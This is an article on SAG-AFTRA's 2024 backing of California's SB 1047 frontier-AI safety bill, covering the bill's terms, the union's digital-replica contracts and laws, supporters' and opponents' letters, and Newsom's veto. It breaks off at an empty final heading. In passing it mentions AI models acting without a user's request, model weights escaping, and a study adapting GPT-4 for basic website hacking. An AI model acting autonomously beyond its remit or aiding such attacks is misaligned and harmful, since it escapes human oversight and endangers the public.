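# SAG-AFTRA's 2024 endorsement of California's SB 1047 AI safety bill

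## What SB 1047 required, and what SAG-AFTRA had sought on AI before it

In September 2024 SAG-AFTRA, a union of about 160,000 American actors, broadcasters, recording artists and other media performers, asked Governor Gavin Newsom of California to sign SB 1047, a state bill on catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Before backing the bill, the union had mostly sought AI rules that protected its members' voices, faces and pay, none of which SB 1047 addressed.

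State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024 as the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Its sponsors (in California, outside groups that formally back a bill) were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

### Which models, and which harms

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to what it called covered models. A model was covered only if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that much computing would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices on the day training began. Once prices fell far enough for a dollar to buy more than 10¹⁸ operations, a developer could exceed 10²⁶ operations for less than $100 million and stay outside the bill.

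The bill set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated both computing thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have been adjusted only for inflation. A start-up that spent $5 million fine-tuning someone else's model would therefore have had no duties under the bill.

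The disasters that the bill aimed to prevent went under the name "critical harm". There were four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
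- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

A covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin gave the example of a model that helps someone release a bioweapon by pulling together obscure virology papers with an expert's skill. That harm would still count because, although the papers are public, an ordinary person could not have done the work.

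### What a developer had to do

Before training began, a developer had to have protections in place against theft of the model and tampering with it, including by sophisticated attackers. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. If outsiders had downloaded an open model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), the developer did not have to be able to shut down their copies. A developer that shut a model down also had to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure.

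The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol before training. It had to set out how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm and under what conditions it would shut the model down, in enough detail for a third party to check whether staff had followed the protocol. The developer had to make senior people responsible for compliance, publish the protocol with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and public safety, and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

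A second set of duties applied before a developer released a model or used it itself for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to that model. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

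Each year after that, the developer had to re-examine its safeguards, hire an independent auditor (from 1 January 2026) and publish a redacted audit report. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, also had to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the Attorney General, the first within 30 days of release. The developer had to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request, in each case only if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

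The whistleblower section was the part of SB 1047 closest to ordinary labor law, and it applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. It barred developers from preventing employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General or the state Labor Commissioner, or retaliating against them for doing so. "Employees" included contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on critical-harm risks. An employee needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was breaking the safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In the second case, the protection applied even if the model was not a covered one and the employer had broken no law. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to anyone who filed one.

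The Attorney General could enforce the bill by suing for civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and then $30 million. These penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also seek damages and a court order to stop a violation. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider, among other things, how its protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

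The bill also set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations, and a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Labor organizations appear in the text only once, among the categories from which the state would pick the planning group's 14 members.

### The August amendments and the votes

Much of this dates from August 2024, when Wiener amended the bill after talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. According to Calvin, earlier drafts would have penalized developers even for violations that harmed nobody and threatened no imminent harm. The amendments also replaced the requirement of "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", a standard familiar from injury lawsuits. Wiener dropped the penalty of perjury for false certifications and a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division,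 whose main tasks passed to the Government Operations Agency. The amendments also added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning.

Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors and had reason to present the package as a set of concessions. Most of it was, but the successive official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the same amendments also brought the first compulsory audits forward from 2028 to 2026 and added a duty to publish protocols and audit reports.

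According to the legislative history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the Senate first passed the bill on 21 May, 32–1. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August, 48–16, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by an official count of 30–9. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gives 29–9 for that last vote, perhaps because the office wrote it before the clerk had recorded the final aye. Senate noes rose from one to nine between May and August, even though the August changes had mostly softened the bill. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September.

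### The 2023 strike

The year before SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, its film and television actors struck against the Hollywood studios for 118 days, from 14 July to 9 November 2023. Streaming pay and AI were both major issues. When the strike began, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said the studios wanted to scan background actors for one day's pay and then own the rights to their likenesses indefinitely. The studios denied this and said their proposal let them use a scan only in the film for which the actor had signed on.

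The contract that ended the strike set rules for digital replicas, meaning realistic computer-generated copies of a person's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) explains them. A producer who wants to scan an actor must give 48 hours' notice, obtain consent and pay for the time. The producer also needs consent to use the replica to create a performance the actor never gave. That consent must include a "reasonably specific description of the intended use" and appear in a clause that the actor signs or initials separately. Consent for one film does not carry over to another, with a narrow exception for projects the producer names at the outset, such as the parts of a trilogy.

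Producers who use an actor's digital replica must pay for the days of work it replaces, at the actor's usual daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher. If a producer films an actor for three days and then uses the replica in scenes that would have taken two more, the producer owes two more days' pay. There are exceptions. *Digital Replicas 101*, SAG-AFTRA's guide for members, explains that an actor whose fee would have covered the extra days anyway gets nothing more for them. Background actors are protected differently, because producers may not use replicas to fill the number of background jobs that the contract reserves for humans.

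The contract gave weaker protection against "synthetic performers", computer-made characters who resemble no identifiable actor. If a producer wants to use one in place of a human actor, the union gets notice and a chance to bargain, but it can't refuse. The two sides agreed only to keep meeting about whether studios should pay for training AI systems on members' past work. Some members thought the AI terms were too soft, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *SAG-AFTRA ratifies new contract with Hollywood studios*. Members still approved the contract with 78 percent of the vote, on a turnout of 38 percent.

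### From the contract to state law

This contract bound only the employers who signed it and ran only until 30 June 2026. State law could protect performers who weren't covered by the contract, and would still apply after it expired. In the summer of 2024 the union was pressing for such laws while its video game performers were on strike, again over AI. In the *Los Angeles Times* article *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas*, the union calls AI's exploitation of members' work and likenesses an "existential threat". It was referring to performers' livelihoods, although in debates about catastrophic AI risk the phrase usually refers to the survival of humanity.

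SAG-AFTRA was the official sponsor of two California bills. AB 2602, by Assemblymember Ash Kalra, dealt with living performers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Contracts against public policy* (2024), describes it as building on the strike settlement. The committee had received no timely opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37–1. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2602* (2024) makes a contract clause permitting a digital replica unenforceable if the replica would do work the person would otherwise have done in person, the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and neither a lawyer nor a union negotiated replica terms on the person's behalf.

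Under the text of AB 2602, either a specific description or professional representation is enough to keep a digital replica clause enforceable, although SAG-AFTRA and the Office of the Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom signs bills to protect digital likeness of performers* (2024), described the law as requiring both. AB 2602 therefore does not protect a performer whose lawyer negotiated the replica rights and agreed in clear writing to a vague clause.

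AB 1836, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covered digital replicas of dead performers. California already let heirs control the use of a dead celebrity's likeness in advertising and merchandise, but it exempted films, songs and other expressive works. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1836* (2024), anyone who puts a digital replica of a dead performer into a film or recording without the heirs' consent owes them $10,000 or their actual damages, whichever is greater. News, parody, documentary and fleeting uses are exempt. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Use of likeness* (2024) records opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce and from the Motion Picture Association, which feared lawsuits against filmmakers who tell true stories. Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove the wording that most troubled the association.

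Newsom signed both bills on 17 September 2024 at the union's headquarters in Los Angeles. By then he had had SB 1047 for eight days, and the press had reported six days earlier that the union had sent him a letter asking him to sign it. Neither the union's account of the ceremony nor the governor's mentions SB 1047. Fran Drescher, the union's president, did address more than replicas, however. She called AI a threat to workers in every industry and said that "no technology should be introduced into society without extreme caution".

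### A copied voice and a power grid

The replica bills and SB 1047 overlapped very little in law. If an actor records dialogue for one film and a copy of that voice is used in another without permission, the 2023 contract gives the actor a claim for money, provided the producer has signed it. If the producer relies on a vague clause in the actor's own agreement, AB 2602 may void that clause. SB 1047 would have offered the actor nothing, because the copying caused no deaths, the loss is far below $500 million, and the software that cloned the voice may well have cost far less than $100 million to train.

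If an attacker got precise instructions from a covered model for breaking into a power grid's control systems, and the blackout did $600 million of damage, that would have been a critical harm under SB 1047. The Attorney General could have sued the developer if it had skipped its tests or failed to take reasonable care over safeguards. AB 2602 and AB 1836 would not apply, because the case involves no performer, contract or likeness. An actor affected by the blackout would have the same interest in SB 1047 as anyone else in the city.

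## What the union and its leaders told Newsom

Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to sign or veto SB 1047. On 10 September, the day after the bill reached him, SAG-AFTRA asked its members on X to support it. The next day, the journalist Garrison Lovely made public a letter the union had sent the governor, in The Verge article *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). The article also made public letters from the National Organization for Women, a large feminist group, and Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women.

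The endorsement was therefore already public when the letter appeared. Lovely doesn't date the letter or say who signed it. He quotes a few lines and paraphrases the rest, which is enough to follow the union's reasoning.

### From stolen likenesses to catastrophic risk

The union wrote that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses". It cited deepfake pornography (fake sexual images or video of real people, here made without their consent) and the theft of performers' likenesses, both of which had already happened to its members. It then outlined the bill's requirements to test for and guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of bioweapons. The union called the bill "a measured first step" and concluded that policymakers "have a responsibility to step in and protect our members and the public".

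The claim about members is well founded. SAG-AFTRA had already campaigned against deepfake pornography by helping State Senator Connie Leyva introduce SB 564, a bill to ban digitally created nude and sex scenes made without the performer's consent. In an action alert asking members to lobby for the bill, SAG-AFTRA complained of fake sex tapes and of mainstream filmmakers who had used digital technology to show performers naked without permission, and called both practices forms of sexual abuse.

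That experience is harder to use as an argument for SB 1047. A performer whose face appears in a fake sex tape has learned something about how people abuse new technology and how slowly the law responds. That is a reason to doubt that voluntary promises from AI companies will be enough, and the doubt can reasonably extend to companies that build much larger models. But it has almost no bearing on whether one of those models could help somebody make a pathogen. That depends on what the model can supply beyond a search engine, how much laboratory skill the user still needs, and whether the safeguards hold up, and actors have no special knowledge of these questions.

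SB 1047 also would not have regulated the people responsible for stolen likenesses, who were users of cheap image generators and, in the union's earlier campaign, some filmmakers. A reader could agree with everything the union wrote about stolen likenesses and still oppose the bill.

A more modest reading of the argument is probably closer to what the union meant. With deepfakes, lawmakers could wait until people got hurt and then write a law, though victims suffered from the delay. The same delay could do far more harm if the danger is a mass-casualty weapon, so the state should act earlier. This is a good argument for precaution, but only for someone who already thinks there is a real chance of such a weapon. To show that there was, SB 1047's supporters had to rely on expert warnings. Lovely reports that the two women's groups cited such warnings in their letters, but he mentions no such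 citation in the union's.

After the veto, Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt, two of the union's best-known members, wrote *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake* for TIME. They said actors had been through a "crash course" in AI's downsides because it was threatening their livelihoods. They found other risks "even more alarming", but told readers, "Don't take our word for it," and pointed to a letter from AI company employees and a statement in which leading scientists and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

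### Two letters about training data

SAG-AFTRA did not sign a joint letter dated 19 September that asked Newsom to approve SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill on the data that companies use to train AI. The copy posted by the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2024) has two signatories: Tim Friedlander, NAVA's president, and Evelina Ayrapetyan, a fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

Friedlander and Ayrapetyan made a different case from the union's. They praised Newsom for signing AB 2839, a law against election deepfakes, and described the two bills still on his desk as negotiated compromises. They cited a fall in Americans' trust in AI systems from 50 to 35 percent. They argued that regulation and innovation can coexist, and wanted technology companies to be transparent and accountable. They didn't mention weapons or cyberattacks, the main subject of SB 1047.

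SAG-AFTRA joined a coalition letter that concerned only AB 2013. According to the Transparency Coalition (2024), which organized for the bill, the other signatories included the Authors Guild and the National Music Publishers' Association. AB 2013 required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including who owned it and whether the developer had bought or licensed it. The bill was much closer to the union's usual concerns than SB 1047 was. The 2023 strike had left open whether studios should pay for training AI on members' past work, and a performer who wants to be paid for that first needs to know who has used it.

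The coalition released its letter, which SAG-AFTRA signed as an organization, on 24 September. An open letter from Hollywood in support of SB 1047 came out the same day, and the union's leaders signed it as individuals.

### The artists' letter

More than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians signed the artists' letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). They included Pedro Pascal, Ava DuVernay, Shonda Rhimes and the songwriter Diane Warren. The signatories were a broader group than SAG-AFTRA, since some of them, such as Abrams and Rhimes, are producers who hire the union's members.

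Lovely's second article for The Verge, *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* (2024), lists many of the union's leaders among the signatories. Drescher signed, as did Crabtree-Ireland, who was the union's national executive director as well as its chief negotiator, and Joely Fisher, its secretary-treasurer. So did 12 national board members, among them Sean Astin and Rosie O'Donnell.

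The signatories thanked Newsom for the two digital replica laws he had signed a week earlier, but wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone." The union had based its argument on harm to performers, while the artists relied on the views of people who build AI. They wrote that grave threats from the technology "used to be the stuff of science fiction, but not anymore", and that although the bill's "billionaire opponents" called such fears fantastical, many leading engineers, academics and policymakers disagreed. They cited the AI company employees' letter and said SB 1047 would put in place the safeguards these insiders were asking for.

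This is a better argument for this bill than the union's because it uses evidence about the harms the bill covered. But if the case rests on what engineers believe, an actor's signature adds publicity but no evidence. Other AI experts opposed SB 1047.

The artists openly appealed to Newsom as political supporters. "We are your supporters. We voted for you," they wrote, adding that they wanted to keep believing he would stand up for everyone and "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants". According to the text of the letter on Deadline, they also claimed that 77 percent of Californians approved of the bill and asked why the governor would not sign it. Among the signatories, Hamill, Rhimes and Ruffalo had supported him in his 2021 recall election, Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign, and Fonda had campaigned beside him against oil drilling.

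As another reason to sign the bill, the signatories wrote to Newsom that California could set a "practical and positive example" for the country and the world, as quoted in MLex's *California AI safety bill should be signed, actors, filmmakers, music artists tell governor* (2024).

A person in contact with the artists told Lovely that one of the signatories had written the letter, and that many of the celebrities had read the whole bill and formed views on particular sections. Lovely treats the signatory's authorship as a sign of genuine enthusiasm. It may be, but his source is anonymous and plainly sympathetic. The same person said that some of the celebrities felt "Newsom has played them" and suspected him of signing the replica bills with great fanfare so that the public would not notice when he vetoed what they called the "big one". Others trusted him to do the right thing.

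The bill's sponsors also had a campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, that asked creators and influencers to record short videos and offered them talking points, a draft script and feedback. At least 11 SAG-AFTRA members had posted in support of SB 1047 before the artists' letter came out. There is no sign that any particular actor read from a script, and at least one of the videos contains lines that a campaign would probably not have written.

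### What individual leaders and members said

The comedian Adam Conover made that video. He called himself a big critic of AI and dismissed much of the talk of a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing". He supported the bill anyway, because he thought the billionaires running the industry were causing "real risks they are not doing enough to prevent". His position is consistent, because a person could use a model to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, two of the harms the bill aimed to prevent, without any uprising.

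Ruffalo was less careful about what the bill covered. In an Instagram post described in The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024), he warned that AI could assist terrorist attacks, "steal jobs" and produce deepfakes, and asked Newsom to protect people from its worst harms. SB 1047 targeted the first of these and would have done nothing about jobs. Gordon-Levitt argued for caution in general terms. In a statement reported by the Los Angeles Times, he suggested replacing Silicon Valley's "Move fast and break things" with moving as fast as possible while taking care not to break anything.

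Joely Fisher gave the broadest reason of any of the union's officers. She told Lovely that "our community" cared about safe AI development as well as the protections Newsom had just signed, and that Newsom should sign this bill too "for humanity and his legacy". She also said that guardrails on big technology companies "won't stifle innovation", but she gave no argument for this, the main point in dispute between the two sides.

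Jason Winston George, a *Grey's Anatomy* actor who sat on the national board and had been on the union's negotiating team during the strike, explained why performers in particular should care. "We're the canaries in the coal mine," he said. He said bargaining over AI had made members acutely aware of how much it would change things, which was why so many spoke up. He was not afraid of AI, he said, and only wanted guardrails on it.

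The canary comparison is a good one for job losses, since actors were early to face machines that copy their work and other workers may well face the same problem later. It fits catastrophic AI risk much less well, because performers would have no earlier warning of an engineered pandemic than anyone else.

George's other comparison fits better. He likened Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers, to the anguished physicist in the film *Oppenheimer*. Hinton was warning about a technology he had helped build, and George, like the artists who signed the letter, was asking Newsom to listen to him.

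Besides signing the artists' letter, Astin sent Newsom a detailed letter of his own on the same day, in which he mentioned his recent master's degree in public administration. He argued that the state still needed SB 1047 after the replica laws because it was "the only bill that seeks to regulate the largest of the large language models" and the computer clusters behind them. Taken literally, this is a slight overstatement, since AB 2013 would also have applied to the companies that make those models, though it dealt only with their training data.

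Drescher and Crabtree-Ireland had the most authority to speak for SAG-AFTRA, but neither The Verge nor the Los Angeles Times quotes them on SB 1047 beyond the letter they signed. Their signatures and those of 12 board members show strong support among the union's leaders, but don't amount to a vote by the board or the union's 160,000 members. The evidence for the union's position as an institution is its own letter and its post on X.

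The bill's supporters did not always distinguish between the union and individual artists. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a Center for AI Safety Action Fund press release issued on the day of the veto, the sponsors counted SAG-AFTRA among the unions behind the bill and listed "180+ artists" separately. Further down, under the single heading "SAG-AFTRA Leaders and Artists", they offered reporters interviews with Joely Fisher, Astin, George, the board member Frances Fisher and Ruffalo. They described Ruffalo only as an actor and activist.

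## Allies, opponents and the governor's veto

SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047 when the bill was awaiting only Governor Newsom's decision. The union joined an unusual group of supporters that included feminists, AI scientists and Elon Musk. Most of the AI industry and several of California's best-known Democrats opposed the bill.

### The sponsors and the women's groups

The bill's three sponsors had different concerns. One of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lobbies on catastrophic AI risk. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told The Verge that the bill could be Newsom's "Pat Brown moment", a reference to the governor who signed a pioneering law on car exhaust in 1966. He expected the rest of the country to follow California again.

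Sunny Gandhi, vice president for political affairs at the youth organization Encode Justice, blamed Congress in *Setting the Record Straight* for letting social media grow unchecked, and wanted lawmakers to act on AI before the harm was done. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* is a blog post based on anonymous accounts from the bill's supporters. According to the post, Economic Security California Action, a more conventional progressive group, wanted the benefits of AI shared widely and came up with CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

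Like SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women (NOW), which has about 500,000 members, had campaigned on an AI issue that SB 1047 did not address, in its case deepfake pornography. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge she saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold big technology companies accountable. In her letter to Newsom, she wrote that the dangers experts described would fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, including women. The Verge quotes no evidence for this, and it isn't obvious that a blackout or an engineered pathogen would hurt women more than men.

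Fund Her, a political committee, wrote that there was a race to build the first "independent thinking AI" and that once it was built, it would be too late for guardrails. Its president, Valerie McGinty, said that social media had greatly harmed children and that the harm was proving hard to reverse. SAG-AFTRA made a similar argument about deepfakes.

### Scientists, employees and Anthropic

The bill's best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reproduces a statement in which Hinton said that forty years earlier nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would come. He wanted "legislation with real teeth" and thought SB 1047 struck a sensible balance. A reposted copy of The Verge's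 first article wrongly lists a third pioneer, Yann LeCun of Meta, as an endorser, but he opposed the bill.

On 9 September, the day the bill reached Newsom, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta (Lovely counts "over 110") published a statement supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* lists Hinton among the signatories, along with Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, and the head of legal at Musk's company xAI. The signatories wrote that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers. The second claim mattered more to the dispute over the bill, since opponents said the science of testing was too immature to write into law. The signatories were well placed to judge that because they had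 worked at these companies, though their views may not have been typical of their colleagues'.

KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that Musk announced his support on X in late August, calling it "a tough call". Supporters valued his endorsement because he was hard to portray as hostile to technology or fond of Democratic regulation. He also ran a company that was building large AI models.

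Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was more guarded. It had earlier told Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the new version was about halfway between the original and what the company had asked for. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was "not certain of this".

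Amodei thought AI might make serious misuse possible within one to three years. He saw the bill's main benefit as requiring every large developer to have a safety protocol and be honest about it. At the time, some companies had no such protocol, and nothing prevented those that did from misleading the public about their test results. He still worried that the Attorney General could go to court before any harm occurred, and that the state might handle the new audits badly. He also thought the whistleblower protections were too broad and open to abuse, though even some of the bill's leading opponents in Congress said they would support them.

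Lovely thought this might be the most convincing letter for judging the bill on its merits, because Anthropic was likely to be one of the few companies the law would bind. Amodei's letter says that Google and OpenAI already had protocols similar to Anthropic's, and both companies opposed the bill. This weakens the objection that the bill would have required little of Anthropic while imposing a protocol on its rivals.

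### The opponents' case

OpenAI, Google and Meta each wrote to object to the bill. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned harder against it, and the California and U.S. Chambers of Commerce asked Newsom to veto it. On 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to him opposing the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Politico noted that Wiener might one day run for Pelosi's San Francisco seat against her daughter. Pelosi said on KQED that her position had nothing to do with elections.

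**Open source.** When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run or adapt the model. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that develop or share open software, told Wiener that his bill needed improvement to avoid harming this work. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren argued that if original developers were liable when others misused their models, they would stop publishing them, and small companies that relied on those models would suffer. She added that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model whose developer could switch it off at any time.

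Wiener had already answered the point about switching models off, writing to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July that the shutdown rule covered only models still in the developer's control. SafeSecureAI (2024), a site supporting the bill, posted his letter. Gandhi added that anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would take over responsibility for its safety.

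The reply on liability is less complete. If a terrorist group had spent $1 million retraining a published model on pathogen data, the original developer would still have had to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent this. The California Chamber of Commerce raised a similar case in a flyer against the bill, *FLOOR ALERT*, but overstated it by claiming that the developer would be "automatically liable". Even so, some companies might well have chosen not to publish their largest models. Supporters could reasonably accept that, since nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, and Anthropic counted the shared responsibility among the bill's benefits.

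OpenAI (2024) wrote that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and Meta said it could make the state unfavorable for developing AI, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Y Combinator claimed that companies based elsewhere would escape the rules. Wiener replied that this was wrong, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Amodei called the threats to leave "just theater".

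Moving the head office would have achieved nothing, but Lofgren suggested that a company might stay put and refuse to release its models in California. She pointed out that Meta had just withheld advanced models from Europe because of rules there. Gandhi answered that abandoning the world's fifth-largest economy made no business sense. That is probably true of a complete withdrawal, but Meta's decision shows that a company may withhold a particular product even from a market larger than California.

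OpenAI argued that biological and nuclear weapons were national security matters, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle, and that separate state laws would create a confusing patchwork. It accepted state regulation of deepfakes and bias in hiring. Under that division, SAG-AFTRA could still have pursued its usual state bills, but not SB 1047. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) said they had defended California's privacy laws against federal interference, but thought the national interest in this case was too great for a state to go first.

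Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally deal with the problem, but he doubted that it would. He noted that Californians would have no data protection if the state had waited for Congress to act on privacy, as reported in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. Gandhi told the House Democrats that if they disliked a state law, they could pass a federal one to override it. Anthropic also thought that federal rules might be better in theory, but did not expect Congress to act in time. Leaving the issue to Congress was the opponents' weakest argument, because they were asking California to give up a law in favor of a federal one that did not exist.

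Lofgren also objected that SB 1047 concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored "demonstrable" ones, such as nonconsensual deepfakes and job losses. SAG-AFTRA's members knew both harms well, and the union had cited its experience of deepfakes as a reason to sign the bill.

Gandhi called this a false choice and said the state needed laws on both. The union was backing SB 1047 and the replica bills at the same time, and Newsom could have signed all three, which supports Gandhi's point. Lofgren had a stronger argument when she said there was little evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. In reply, Gandhi cited a study in which researchers had adapted GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for "rudimentary" hacking of websites, and said AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons. This was evidence of a worrying trend but did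 not show that any existing model could cause a critical harm. However, the bill was meant for models more powerful than those already on the market.

Some of the opponents' claims were inaccurate. Y Combinator had said that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, but the perjury clause in the early draft applied only to people who knowingly lied to the state. Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) warned Newsom that opponents had also misdescribed the shutdown rule and which developers the bill covered.

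### Newsom at Dreamforce

Newsom first discussed the bill at length in mid-September at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce in San Francisco. He was speaking with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, who is godfather to Newsom's eldest child. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), Newsom had watched two leading AI figures argue backstage over whether he should sign.

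Newsom said on stage that AI was "a space where we dominate" and that he wanted to keep it that way. He also felt a responsibility to address the more extreme concerns about the technology, which he said many of its promoters shared. But he feared a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", and asked which risks were "demonstrable" and which "hypothetical", a distinction Lofgren had drawn in August. "I can't solve for everything," he said, according to Lovely, who thought he was leaning toward a veto.

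In an interview that month, Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that the bill was a rare one whose outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been joking, but the remark encouraged both sides to keep calling. The sponsors say more than 4,000 supporters called his office in September. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, released an AI-generated rock song urging a veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

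### The veto message

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, one day before his deadline. In his message to the State Senate, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the supporters' case. He agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

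Newsom objected to regulating models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on a large model even when people used it for the most basic tasks. He wanted the law to take into account whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or involved critical decisions or sensitive data. He also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

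Newsom was right that the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that was cheap to train. In his July letter, Wiener defended the computing threshold on the grounds that it exempted models that testing had already shown to be incapable of critical harm. That was a good reason to exempt the models of 2024, but it did not show that cheaper, more efficient models built later would be safe.

Newsom's alternative, judging AI systems by where they operate, suits software that screens job applicants or recommends medical treatment better than it suits the harms SB 1047 covered. When a general chatbot helps someone design a pathogen, the setting is an ordinary conversation, and the danger comes from the information the model can provide and who is asking for it. If small models are dangerous too, the natural remedy is to extend the law to them, which few of the companies fighting SB 1047 would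 have welcomed.

Newsom's reasoning was close to what the bill's opponents had been telling him. He objected that the bill left out small models, and the California Chamber of Commerce had made the same argument in its flyer, which called the bill "overly broad and too narrow" for equating size with risk. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anybody really held this view, and said that there was no constituency for rejecting the bill on those grounds. Newsom's message also shares a phrase with Lofgren's August letter, "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". He may have taken it from her or from somebody who had read her letter.

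Wiener answered that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and complained that the governor's office had not raised these criticisms while there was still time to amend the text. He said that voluntary promises from AI companies were unenforceable and that the veto left the companies under no binding federal or state limits. The complaint about timing is fair, because Newsom objected to the bill's basic design, which had used a computing threshold for months.

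After the veto, Lofgren commended Newsom and repeated that AI rules should be based on data and come from the federal government. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him for protecting innovation. In *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*, Nunes of NOW accused him of siding with "unregulated Big Tech" and said he had failed his constituents.

### The union's response and its influence

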